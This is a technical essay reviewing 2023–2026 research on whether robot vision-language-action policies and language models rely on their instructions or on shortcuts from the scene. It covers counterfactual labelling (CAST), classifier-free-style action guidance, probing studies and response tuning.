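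The analogy is loose, because an autoencoder's training also penalises use of the code, while a policy's training doesn't penalise use of the instruction. *APT* (2026) gives another reason why a policy might still learn to ignore its instruction, though it is only an argument from simplicity. A vision-only policy is simpler than a full one, so when it performs nearly as well, gradient descent from a randomly initialised action module should tend towards it. Base OpenVLA has no such module, because it produces actions through its pretrained language model, and it depended on its instructions in every LIBERO suite. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't confirm it.

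### How CAST builds its labels

The recordings show small wheeled robots, four-legged robots and off-road vehicles driving indoors and outdoors. Glossop and colleagues divide each drive into segments according to the robot's motion and label each segment with one of six atomic commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop. A vision-language model then uses the images to write the hindsight labels, which are instructions that describe what the robot did.

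The counterfactual labels come from the boundaries between segments, where the robot could have done something else. The vision-language model picks one of these points and proposes a different instruction, along with the atomic command that matches it. For a robot that drove straight down a hallway, the new instruction might be "navigate along the left wall". A small policy trained only on the atomic commands then turns the command into a short sequence of movements. This policy is easy to train because the researchers computed its commands from the movements. In the finished dataset, the same image appears with several instructions, each with its own action.

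Other researchers change the instruction to fit the action. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) relabel a robot's failed attempts with what it did, an approach also used for language-model agents. CAST adds actions the robot could have taken but didn't.

### A lower bound on what the instruction contributes

The earlier bound, H(ℓ | o), put a ceiling on how much an instruction can contribute. Glossop and colleagues derive a floor. Let ℓ^a be the atomic command. Anyone can work it out from the robot's motion, so it depends on the full instruction only through the action. Processing a signal can't add information to it, which gives

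I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ I(ℓ^a; ℓ | o) = H(ℓ^a | o) − H(ℓ^a | ℓ, o)

The first term on the right measures how varied the atomic commands are in a given situation. The second measures how uncertain the atomic command remains once you know the full instruction. The floor is high when the same view leads to many different movements and each instruction specifies which one to make.

Suppose the data for one junction contain "turn left", "turn right" and "go forward" equally often. The first term is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If every full instruction implies exactly one of the three, the second term is zero, and the best instruction-blind model has an average loss at least 1.58 bits higher than the best model that uses the instruction. If the vision-language model wrote "explore the corridor" in all three cases, the second term would also be 1.58 bits and the floor would be zero. With only six atomic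 commands, the floor cannot exceed log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

Mistakes in the labels lower the floor quickly. If 30% of the instructions at this junction were wrong, split evenly between the other two commands, the floor would fall from 1.58 bits to 0.40. Glossop and colleagues asked 11 people to check 20 hindsight and 20 counterfactual labels, and the judges accepted about 60–70% of them. The judges could reject a label for reasons other than direction, such as a movement that would have hit something, so the loss of information is probably smaller than in this example.

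The inequality holds if the atomic command can be recovered from the action, but Glossop and colleagues only assume that more mutual information means better instruction following, which they call "a reasonable, though simple, conceptual model". They prompt for varied, distinct instructions and expect this to raise the lower bound, without computing either entropy. Like the log-ratio, the bound can't detect a consistent error, such as a vision-language model always confusing left with right.

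### Navigation and manipulation tests

Glossop and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on the CAST data. They also trained an otherwise identical model on the same recordings with only the hindsight labels. They tested both on 27 prompts, five times each, in an office hallway, a kitchen and common area, and a public park.

| Type of prompt | Example | Successes with counterfactual labels | Successes without |
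|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "Move to the purple cushion" | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Continuous | "Move along the benches" | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Referential | "Move to the left of the chair" | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| All | | 68 of 135 | 23 of 135 |

Adding up the published results for each prompt gives success rates of 50% and 17%, a gap of 33 points. The headline figures differ slightly, at 53% and a gap of 27 points, but the improvement is large either way.

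The small gap on referential prompts comes from two of the nine prompts, which told the robot to pass a pillar on the left or on the right. The standard model, trained without counterfactual labels, succeeded every time on both, while the CAST model succeeded once in five attempts on each. A robot acting purely from habit couldn't pass on both sides from the same starting point, so the standard model may have used the instruction here. On the other seven referential prompts, the CAST model succeeded 15 times and the standard model 4 times.

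Two further comparisons help explain where the improvement comes from. In the first, a smaller network without a fine-tuned language model, trained on the CAST data, succeeded in 44 trials, nearly twice as many as the large model without counterfactual labels. The data therefore helped even without the large model, although CAST also adds training examples, and none of these comparisons controls for their number. In the second, a vision-language model chose atomic commands while the robot was driving and the small policy carried them out, which succeeded in only 26 trials. When labelling recordings, the vision-language model can choose points where it has a sensible alternative to suggest, but at run time it has to decide at every step, and a bad decision can end in a collision.

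The researchers also applied CAST to a robot arm, with six tasks such as "put the mushroom in the pot" and ten trials of each. With no other objects on the table, the CAST model succeeded in 35 of 60 trials and the standard model in 32. With distractor objects added, the standard model fell to 19. The published total for the CAST model with distractors is 35, but the results for the six tasks add up to 32.

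The gain is larger in clutter because the robot's habitual task is less likely to be the requested one. Suppose a robot can complete any of the possible tasks with probability s, and its habitual task is the requested one with probability q. A robot that ignores language succeeds with probability qs, and one that obeys succeeds with probability s, so learning to obey adds (1 − q)s. If the mushroom is the only object on the table, q is close to 1 and obeying adds almost nothing. Distractors lower q, which increases the gain. With 60 trials per condition, though, the difference between the robot arm's gains with and without clutter could still be partly due to chance. Results also varied a lot between tasks. In clutter, for example, the standard model put the mushroom on the plate in eight of ten trials, while the CAST model did so in four.

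### What counterfactual demonstrations change inside a model

Some policies ignore the requested object even though they have information about it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) put four policies in familiar LIBERO scenes and asked for an object other than the usual one. In 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, the robot went for the usual object anyway. For two of the policies, they also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a fixed model's internal activations as input. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly.

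Jiang and colleagues took those activations from the positions of the instruction's words, where one would expect to find the object's name. To act on the name, a policy also has to connect it with a place in the image. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, tested for this connection in world action models, which are robot policies that are built on video generators and learn to predict future images along with actions. They used a probe to classify each image patch, based on its activations, as part of the requested object or of another candidate. The probe would score 50% if it found no trace of the instruction.

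The first step was to build training scenes in which several instructions were valid. In simulation, a robot might face a white shoe and a brown one, with successful demonstrations of lifting each. Both demonstrations began with the same image and robot position, so only the instruction could determine the right action. Fine-tuning the model OpenWAM on such data raised its success rate in new scenes from 11% to 48%. Average probe accuracy rose from 51.5% to 77.5%.

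The two improvements come from different training runs. The probe result comes from a model trained for longer and tested on scenes from its own training data. The model that reached 48% scored 65.9% on the probe in new scenes, up from 51.4% before fine-tuning. Each model tended to succeed more often on instructions with higher probe accuracy, but with only 15 scenes these correlations weren't statistically significant.

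Ji and colleagues then tested whether making the target easier to decode would improve behaviour. They added a loss that trains the model and small linear classifiers together to mark the requested object in the image, and removed the classifiers after training. For the alternative instructions, the training data included outlines of the right object but no demonstrations. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of alternative feasible instructions in familiar scenes. On this benchmark, OpenWAM's success rate rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. Most of the improvement carried over to scenes left out of the extra training, where the success rate reached 49.6%. Two other models improved from 23.5% to 74.6% and from 12.3% to 29.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks sometimes fell noticeably, as with OpenWAM, which dropped from 94.0% to 89.2%.

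By their account, the instruction adds a signal to the patches of the requested object, while habit adds a stronger one to the patches of the usual object. They isolated the instruction's signal by comparing activations in the same scene under two instructions. Adding 32 times this signal to the patches of the requested object raised OpenWAM's success from 3.8% to 53.0% on a set of picking tasks, with no further training. This requires knowing where the requested object is, so it isn't a practical remedy, but it is good evidence that a strong enough signal can control behaviour. The extra loss had a similar effect, making the instruction's signal in one layer about four times as strong and leaving its direction nearly unchanged.

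Information that a probe can decode does not always affect a model's actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that editing an internal representation related to an agent's decisions did not reliably change its actions in a simple grid world, while editing its written reasoning did. Attention is also an unreliable guide to behavior. Ji and colleagues found no correlation between OpenWAM's success and its attention to the words that distinguished one instruction from another.

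### Choosing a task and carrying it out as told

The instructions in these experiments with world action models mostly specify which object to take or where to put it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls these what-level instructions, since they specify the task. How-level instructions, such as "grasp the carrot by the green end", specify how to do a task that is already settled.

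They tested five policies on simulated tasks, including LangForce and InstructVLA, which were designed to follow instructions better. After each failure, a vision-language model used the video to write one or two sentences of advice, such as telling the robot to move the gripper further right before closing it. The robot then tried again from the same starting point with this advice, with a reversed version of it, or with no advice and a new random seed.

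| Second attempt | Success, three general policies | Success, two policies built for instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed, no advice | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Correct advice | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Reversed advice | 11.8% | 3.4% |

Correct advice lowered success across the five policies from 20.9% to 10.2%, and for most policies it was not clearly better than the opposite advice. Bad advice doesn't explain the drop, since the researchers checked 50 corrections and judged that 44 identified the cause of the failure and that the robot could carry out all 50. The extra length doesn't explain it either, because adding a neutral sentence that told the robot to follow the task instruction gave 19.7% success. The correct advice therefore disturbed the policies' behaviour without guiding it, which means they lacked instruction sensitivity.

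Park and colleagues suspected the training data, in which one sentence usually covers a whole episode. The robot approaches, grasps and carries while the instruction stays the same, so a policy can use language mainly to identify the task. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) gives evidence of this within single episodes. It measures how far a new instruction would move the robot's next action towards the new task, where 1 is a complete change. For the policy π0.5, the figure fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.01 after 20 steps, while the policy's attention to the instruction hardly changed.

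To test their explanation, Park and colleagues kept the demonstrations and added a sentence describing the robot's movement in each segment. This can increase I(a; ℓ | o) without any new actions. People move a carrot to a plate in different ways, and "put the carrot on the plate" doesn't specify which movement comes next, but the added sentence does. CAST instead creates movements that nobody recorded.

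The new labels made the robots respond to directions. The researchers compared each robot's movements under a correction and its reverse, and counted how often the movements differed in the requested direction. The rate was 84% with the new labels, compared with 53% for controls trained on the original instructions and about 50% by chance. But advice still didn't reliably help the robots complete their tasks.

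On tasks that required how-level instructions, the retrained policies did no better than the controls. In one task, the robot had to approach a carrot from a specified side because an invisible barrier blocked the other. In every successful trial, the robot passed over the barrier instead of following the instruction. When told which end of the carrot to grasp, the retrained policies chose the correct end in 35% of successful trials, no better than guessing. Most of the added sentences described directions of movement, but few mentioned parts of objects. Zhao and colleagues' scoring model had a similar limitation.

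Park and colleagues didn't test a policy trained with CAST. Some CAST prompts specify a route, such as which wall to follow, so counterfactual labels may help with how-level instructions when the data include such instructions.

### The same context with several right answers

A language-model version of these methods would need training examples that pair the same context with different instructions, and a correct output for each instruction. For example, one contract could appear once with a request to list the payment dates and once with a request to summarise the obligations, each with a good response. If every request came with a different document, the model might learn to guess the request from the document.

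Each output in a pair must also satisfy only its own request, because an answer that satisfies both doesn't train a model to distinguish them. When Ji and colleagues generated demonstrations, they checked each one against every goal in its scene and counted it as a success only if it met the requested goal and no other. Park and colleagues' results suggest that the pairs should also cover differences in how a task should be done, such as a summary with and without the names of the parties.

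Part of this is easier with text because anyone can reuse a document exactly, while robot researchers often can't recreate the scene in an old recording. Producing the correct outputs may still take a lot of work, but Ji and colleagues' extra loss suggests that marking what the instruction refers to can be enough.

A language model can infer the request from its own partial response, much as a robot policy can infer the task from an arm that is already halfway to the drawer. This can happen, for example, once the response contains two payment dates. Even with well-matched pairs, much of the training signal for using the instruction may therefore come from the first few words of the response.

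## Robot policies guided by the difference an instruction makes

Counterfactual labels change what a policy learns, but another approach leaves the trained policy unchanged. It compares the policy's actions with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference. Fang and colleagues developed such a method in *When Vision Overrides Language*, after measuring how three widely used robot policies behave when the instruction is missing or new.

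### Success without an instruction

They took policies that had received instructions throughout their training on LIBERO, and removed the instruction only at test time.

| Policy | Average with instruction | Average without | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
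| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |

The last four columns give success without an instruction. The blind baseline in LangForce had already shown that a policy could learn most of LIBERO from images alone. These results show that two ordinary policies had largely learned to act from the scene. Both fell to about 10% on Goal, as the blind baseline had. π0 lost most of its success on every suite, which might mean that it follows its instructions closely, though removing the instruction is an imperfect test of this.

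LIBERO requires very little understanding of language. *MINERVA* (Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa, 2026) replaced each instruction with one of 40 task numbers and trained a policy with no language encoder. The policy had 0.99 million parameters and succeeded in 94.6% to 96.75% of trials across three training runs. The reported figure for π0.5, which has about 4 billion parameters, is 97.5%.

Sendai and colleagues then replaced each task's number with that of another task in the same suite, and success fell to 6.5%. The policy therefore depended heavily on its task number, even in suites where the image would have been enough. Likewise, a large drop under a wrong instruction shows that a language-conditioned policy uses the instruction to select a task, but the policy may have memorised the sentence as a label and be unable to act on a new one.

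### New instructions in familiar scenes

The 50 tasks of LIBERO-CF directly test policies on new instructions, such as a request for an object that used to be part of the background. Fang and colleagues recorded how often each policy completed the requested task and how often it completed the scene's original task instead.

π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the original one in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. π0 completed the requested task in 9.6% and the original one in 45.0%, so it needed an instruction in order to work but usually didn't do what a new one asked.

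The instruction did have some effect. π0.5's grasps clustered around the object from the original task when it had no instruction, but a new instruction spread them between that object and the requested one.

On the 15 tasks with background objects, the researchers also removed the original target from the scene and kept the new instruction. Average success across the three policies doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%, and π0.5's rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The policies evidently already had the skills for many of the tasks they had been failing. But success may also have risen partly because a robot that reaches for any remaining object is more likely to reach the right one when there are fewer.

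Zhou, Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025). When they removed the bottle of salad dressing a robot was supposed to pick up, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made nearly the same movements as before. They built a benchmark that changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the surroundings, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. Policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO almost always failed when the positions or the task changed. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that its newer policy also typically fails on changed tasks by going back to the one it learned in that scene.

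### Counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues call their remedy counterfactual action guidance. At each step, it combines two predicted actions:

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

Here a_cond is the action predicted from the images and the instruction, a_uncond is the action predicted from the images alone, and ω is the guidance strength. Setting ω to 0 gives the vision-only action, and 1 gives the ordinary policy's action. Values above 1 move the action further in the direction the instruction moved the prediction. The formula comes from classifier-free guidance, an image generation technique that also has versions for text.

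Suppose the usual object is 10 cm to the left of the gripper and the requested one is 8 cm to the right. The policy aims 10 cm to the left without the instruction and 4 cm to the left with it. The instruction therefore moves the aim 6 cm to the right, which is not far enough. With ω = 1.5, the combined action aims 1 cm to the left, since −10 + 1.5 × 6 = −1. With ω = 3, it aims 8 cm to the right and reaches the requested object, and with ω = 4, it overshoots by 6 cm. If the instruction did not change the prediction, the robot would aim 10 cm to the left at every value of ω.

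This is related to the log-ratio, log p(a | o, ℓ) − log p(a | o). Applied to probabilities, guidance multiplies the vision-only prediction by a power of that ratio:

p_ω(a) ∝ p(a | o) [p(a | o, ℓ) / p(a | o)]^ω

If both predictions are bell curves with the same width σ and with centres a_uncond and a_cond, the logarithm of the right-hand side is, up to a constant,

−[(1 − ω)(a − a_uncond)² + ω(a − a_cond)²] / 2σ²

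This is highest at a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond), the action that the guidance formula gives. Real predictions are often more complicated, because there may be several good ways to reach an object. The formula can then produce a movement that isn't likely under either prediction. Fang and colleagues describe the formula as a heuristic.

They obtained a_uncond in two ways. The training-free version runs the same policy a second time with the instruction removed. The trained-prior version uses a separate policy, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations without instructions. They set ω to 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. Average success on LIBERO-CF was as follows:

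| Policy | Task completed | No guidance | Training-free | Trained prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Requested | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| | Original | 78.6% | 76.3% | 41.0% |
| π0 | Requested | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| | Original | 45.0% | 27.6% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | Requested | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% |
| | Original | 60.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |

Guidance was much better at stopping the old behaviour than at producing the new one. With the trained prior, π0.5's completion rate fell by 24.7 points on the original task but rose by only 8.5 points on the requested one. For π0, the fall was 19.2 points and the rise was 0.8 points.

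The trained prior worked better for all three of these policies, but the training-free version worked better for a fourth, X-VLA, raising its success on requested tasks from 13.8% to 19.5%, compared with 17.1% for the trained prior. One possible weakness of the training-free version is that a missing instruction is unusual input for a policy trained with instructions, which may partly account for the difference between its predictions with and without one. Jiang and colleagues found something similar in action predictions read out from the intermediate layers of four policies. An unrelated random sentence generally changed these predictions more than an instruction that named a different object in the scene.

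Image generators usually learn both predictions in one network, by randomly hiding the text during training. Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5, and its success rate on the background-object tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance. When a scene has only one task in the training data, hiding the instruction teaches the policy to do that task without being told, which strengthens the shortcut that guidance is supposed to counteract.

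On a real robot arm, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and, in most scenes, one demonstration each of two other tasks. Guidance with the trained prior raised success by 17.2 points on average. It helped less when the robot had to choose between identical objects by position. When told to pick up the left-hand cup of three, the robot went for the middle one in eight of ten trials without guidance and in seven with it. Guidance also increased prediction time from 80 to 133 milliseconds and nearly doubled memory use.

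### What guidance can amplify

OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even with twice the guidance strength. Fang and colleagues attribute this to its more entrenched visual habits, which they say require stronger guidance. Alternatively, its actions may hardly respond to the instruction in these scenes, which would leave little to amplify at any strength.

Results from the separate suites partly support both explanations. On the ten tasks that name an object other than the usual one, the trained prior reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success on the original task from 97.6% to 57.0%. The model's success on the requested task stayed at 0.0%, and the gripper touched the requested object in only 3.8% of trials, up from 2.0%. The difference between the two predictions was big enough to disrupt the robot's habit of doing the original task, but it seldom led the robot to the requested object. Increasing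 ω would only amplify the same unhelpful difference. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with the instruction, because two separately trained networks will disagree for other reasons.

On the background-object tasks, guidance raised success from 1.1% to 7.9%, and raised the share of trials in which the gripper touched the requested object from 6.8% to 26.5%. Removing the original target, without guidance, had raised success to 14.4% and contact to 31.9%. Guidance thus achieved about half of the improvement in success that came from removing the original target, so in these scenes the policy probably had some response to the instruction that guidance could amplify. Success stayed low partly because OpenVLA-OFT could rarely complete these tasks even without the original target present.

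A clearer test comes from the real robot. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with zero, one or two demonstrations of each of four alternative tasks, then ran ten trials per task. Added together, the successes were:

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

With no demonstrations, the robot never succeeded on three of the four tasks, even with guidance. Guidance helped only with putting a cup on a plate, which the robot could do in three of ten trials without it. After one demonstration of each task, guidance more than doubled the number of successes. Two demonstrations without guidance worked about as well as one with it, so collecting another demonstration may be the simpler remedy where that is easy.

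*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhan and colleagues) reports a similar pattern for a method based on the same formula. The researchers trained π0.5 on all but two tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite, then trained it briefly on those two. After 10 steps on the two tasks, guidance lowered success on them from 27% to 17%. After 100 steps it made little difference, and after 1,000 steps it raised success from 91% to 98%. With only two tasks these figures are rough, but they fit the idea that guidance helps once a policy has learned most of what it needs.

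Some of the other gains in *Stable Language Guidance* are harder to interpret. Guidance raised π0's success with a blank instruction from 25.2% to 63.4%, which the researchers count as greater robustness. But a robot with no instruction can complete the intended task only by guessing it from the scene. And if the unconditional prediction also used a blank instruction, the two predictions would be the same and guidance would do nothing, so something else must have changed. The researchers also warn that their method may make a robot hesitate when told to "do something", yet π0's success with that command rose from 26.3% to 62.5%.

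Jiang and colleagues, whose probes could identify the requested object in policies that ignored it, estimated how much each input contributed to the action module through attention. On LIBERO, the instruction accounted for 26–28% of this contribution in π0.5 and 19–23% in another policy, GR00T N1.7. They also found that π0.5's internal representations of instructions were grouped by the object named before fine-tuning, but mostly by scene in the middle layers afterwards.

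Counterfactual action guidance works on the final actions, so it can't use information that doesn't reach them. By contrast, Ji and colleagues raised success substantially by strengthening the instruction's signal inside a model. I therefore think it is more accurate to say that guidance is limited because the model's response to the instruction doesn't reach the action than because the model never learned to respond. Jiang and colleagues didn't probe OpenVLA-OFT, so it is unclear which explanation applies to that model.

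### The same comparison during training

Guidance requires two predictions each time the robot acts. LangForce makes a similar comparison during training, so the finished policy runs at its normal speed. Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to a vision-language model, and pass only the model's internal states for these tokens to the module that produces movements. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so queries placed between the images and the instruction contain information from the images alone, while queries placed after both contain information from both.

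Training uses both orders and minimises

L = (1 − λ) L_cond + λ L_blind − β[log p(ℓ | o, q) − log p(ℓ | o)]

where L_cond and L_blind are the imitation losses with and without the instruction, and q stands for the query states. The weights λ and β are 0.3 and 0.1. The term in square brackets is meant to be the log-ratio in its second form, log p(ℓ | a, o) − log p(ℓ | o).

As implemented, the term doesn't quite measure this. Its q comes from the order in which the queries precede the instruction, so q depends only on the images and can't contain any information about the instruction that the images lack. The researchers also block training from changing the second logarithm, so training can only improve the first. In effect, the term trains the model to predict the instruction from the images by way of the queries. This may help the model retain its knowledge of language, but it doesn't directly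 reward actions that depend on the instruction. One result fits this interpretation: the model answered a maths problem with gibberish after ordinary fine-tuning, but could still solve it after training with LangForce.

The main result is that average success on SimplerEnv, a simulator the policy had not seen in training, rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the queries alone gave 57.5%, so most of the improvement came from the training method. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated household tasks, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A baseline that could not see the instructions reached 44.7%.

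These scores don't show how often the policy would follow a different instruction in the same scene. SimplerEnv has only four tasks, each with its own objects, so a policy could improve there by recognising or grasping objects better. A more relevant test used a real arm, which Lian and colleagues trained to pick up four vegetables in the same scene. It succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy. The published totals don't separate wrong vegetables from failed grasps. Park and colleagues also found that LangForce, among other policies, couldn't use correct advice.

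Xu and colleagues use the instruction more directly, to choose between actions that are all physically possible. They first train a model to propose actions from the images, then train a second component to judge how well each proposal fits the instruction.

### General models that control robots directly

In November 2026, Tang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* that a general vision-language model did much better on new tasks. The model receives the instruction, the camera images and the arm's position, reasons in writing, and outputs the next position for the gripper. Ordinary control software moves the arm there, and the model receives new images.

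The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on LIBERO by reinforcement learning. It saw no demonstrations and received a reward only when the simulator judged that it had completed the task. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 76.2% with the same interface. π0.5 remains well ahead on these standard tasks, but not when LIBERO-PRO changes what the robot has to do:

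| Change to the LIBERO task | π0.5 | Trained Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Different task in the same scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Objects' positions swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects' appearance changed | 96.0% | 60.2% |

Tang and colleagues took the LIBERO-PRO results for π0.5 from Zhou and colleagues rather than rerunning the tests. π0.5 outperforms the Qwen model when the movement from its demonstrations is still correct, but falls behind when the movement has to change. The Qwen model fails on about a quarter of the standard tasks, so many of its failures on new ones may be ordinary manipulation failures.

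The training data can't easily explain the difference, because both models trained on LIBERO. Three of LIBERO's four suites have only one task per scene, so the Qwen model could have earned most of its rewards without using its instructions. It may have avoided this shortcut because it could understand instructions before it could control a robot. If its first successes came from following instructions, reinforcement learning would have strengthened that behaviour. A policy that imitates demonstrations is shown the right movements instead of having to find them, so it can learn to predict them from the scene alone.

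Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from whether a model imitates demonstrations or reasons about the task. Reasoning does matter for the Qwen model's performance in general, since its success on standard LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when it reasoned less before each move. But the two models also differ in size, training method and how they control the arm, and none of the experiments separates these factors. The reasoning is also slow, taking about 4.3 seconds per move even on fast hardware.

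## What instruction tuning teaches, and what a contrastive loss adds

Two experiments tested whether language models learn to follow requests from the request-response pairs used in instruction tuning. They removed most or all of the instruction during training, much as Thomason and colleagues had done with navigation agents. The models lost surprisingly little performance in both experiments, but for different reasons.

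### Stripped definitions and wrong examples

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a T5 language model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks from NatInst-V2 and tested it on 119 others. NatInst-V2 is a collection of more than 800 English text tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples.

In the first experiment, each definition was cut down to the list of allowed answers. For example, the definition for a task that involves choosing which of two possible middle sentences makes a short story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2." Most tasks with free-form answers were left with no definition. Models trained and tested this way scored almost as well as models with full definitions, whether they had 10 or 800 training instances per task.

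The second experiment kept the definition but gave the worked example a wrong answer in the right format. With up to 50 training instances per task, models trained on wrong examples did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. With 200, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Much of what these models learned was the answer format. Before tuning, only 27% of the model's answers to classification tasks were among the allowed labels, and 12.8% were correct. After training on one instance per task, 97% were allowed labels and 43% were correct, about the same as the 42.6% expected from picking an allowed label at random. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model learned more than the format.

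The stripped-definition model could still infer the task from the two worked examples in each prompt. If we count the examples as part of o, then H(ℓ | o) is small and the definition adds little information. The models did use their examples, and training on wrong ones did not teach a model to ignore them. When Kung and Peng supplied wrong examples at test time, scores fell even for the model trained on wrong examples, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?".

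Kung and Peng found a similar pattern in a larger model, LLaMA-7B, which scored 59.2% on classification after training with full definitions and 56.6% after training with stripped ones. They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied requests, without training it further. Stripping the definitions lowered its score on free-form tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 44.4 to 34.8. The two drops aren't directly comparable because Alpaca wasn't trained on stripped definitions, but it clearly used the definitions.

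### Training on responses alone

Ordinary instruction tuning minimises the average of −log p(a | ℓ), where a is the response and ℓ is the instruction. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced ℓ with an empty string, so the model learns only what responses look like. They applied this method, called response tuning, to two pretrained models, using the 1,030 responses in LIMA, a small instruction-tuning dataset.

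At test time, the models received instructions as usual. A language model then compared their responses with those from the same pretrained model tuned on complete LIMA pairs. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Change to the pretrained model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Tuned on responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Tuned on maths problems and solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
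| Tuned on titles and poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Tuned on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no tuning | 24.4% | not reported |

Response tuning can't reward a model for using its instruction, because the training data contains no instructions. A navigation agent trained from scratch with blank instructions could not follow a real one, because the part of its network that processes words would have learned nothing about them. Llama-2 and OLMo could follow instructions after response tuning, so they must have learned during pretraining how responses relate to instructions.

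Hewitt and colleagues checked some simpler explanations. Just under 10% of LIMA responses begin by restating the request, which might reveal the missing instruction, but removing most of these restatements left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged, at 43.3%. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the prompt format with meaningless letters lowered Llama's win rate only to 41.8%. Pretraining data may also contain instruction-tuning examples, but OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any.

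### What the pretrained model already knows

A more direct test measured whether a model prefers the right response to an instruction over a response to some other instruction:

p(a | ℓ) > p(a′ | ℓ)

Here a is the response written for ℓ, and a′ is the response to a randomly chosen instruction. A model that ignored ℓ would pass half the time, since a and a′ come from the same collection. Llama-2 passed 80.4% of the time before any tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning. OLMo passed 74.5% of the time before and 74.3% after. The pretrained models were already sensitive to instructions, and tuning didn't improve their results on this test.

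Pretrained models failed to answer because they gave even more probability to text that wasn't a response. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, for example, a pretrained model might write a request for a cake recipe. Response tuning makes response-like text more probable in general, and what the model learned in pretraining can then determine which response it gives.

The hand-written rules illustrate this without any training. One rule gradually raises the probability of ending the response, another penalises repeated words, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. If w is the next word and c is the response so far, the combined model is

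p_new(w | ℓ, c) ∝ p_base(w | ℓ, c) · p_rules(w | c)

The rules don't depend on the instruction. If we compare two possible next words, w and w′, the rules therefore cancel out of any difference between two instructions, ℓ and ℓ′:

log [p_new(w | ℓ, c) / p_new(w′ | ℓ, c)] − log [p_new(w | ℓ′, c) / p_new(w′ | ℓ′, c)]
= log [p_base(w | ℓ, c) / p_base(w′ | ℓ, c)] − log [p_base(w | ℓ′, c) / p_base(w′ | ℓ′, c)]

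All of the new model's sensitivity to instructions comes from the pretrained model. The new model's win rate was still ten times the pretrained model's, and leaving out any one rule reduced it to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

Most of the models tuned on a single kind of text still responded appropriately to other requests, although they could simply have learned to produce that kind of text every time. When asked how US states got their names, the model tuned on poems answered in ordinary prose. The model tuned on maths also gave ordinary answers, but tended to end them with the symbols that mark a final answer in its training data. Only the chess model nearly always produced the kind of text it was tuned on, perhaps because chess games begin in so few ways.

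Many robot policies take the shortcut of acting from the scene without using the instruction, even when they start from a pretrained vision-language model. One likely reason is that pretraining connects instructions with text but not with motor commands. Fine-tuning has to teach the connection to motor commands, often from scenes in which the instruction isn't needed.

### Later tests on stronger models

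*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) repeated response tuning on four newer models and three datasets. Human raters judged answers to 805 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave acceptable answers 5% of the time without tuning, 97% after training on the responses alone in an Alpaca dataset, and 99% after training on the full instruction-response pairs. The gap was larger with Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written pairs, where training on responses alone gave 87% and training on full pairs gave 96%.

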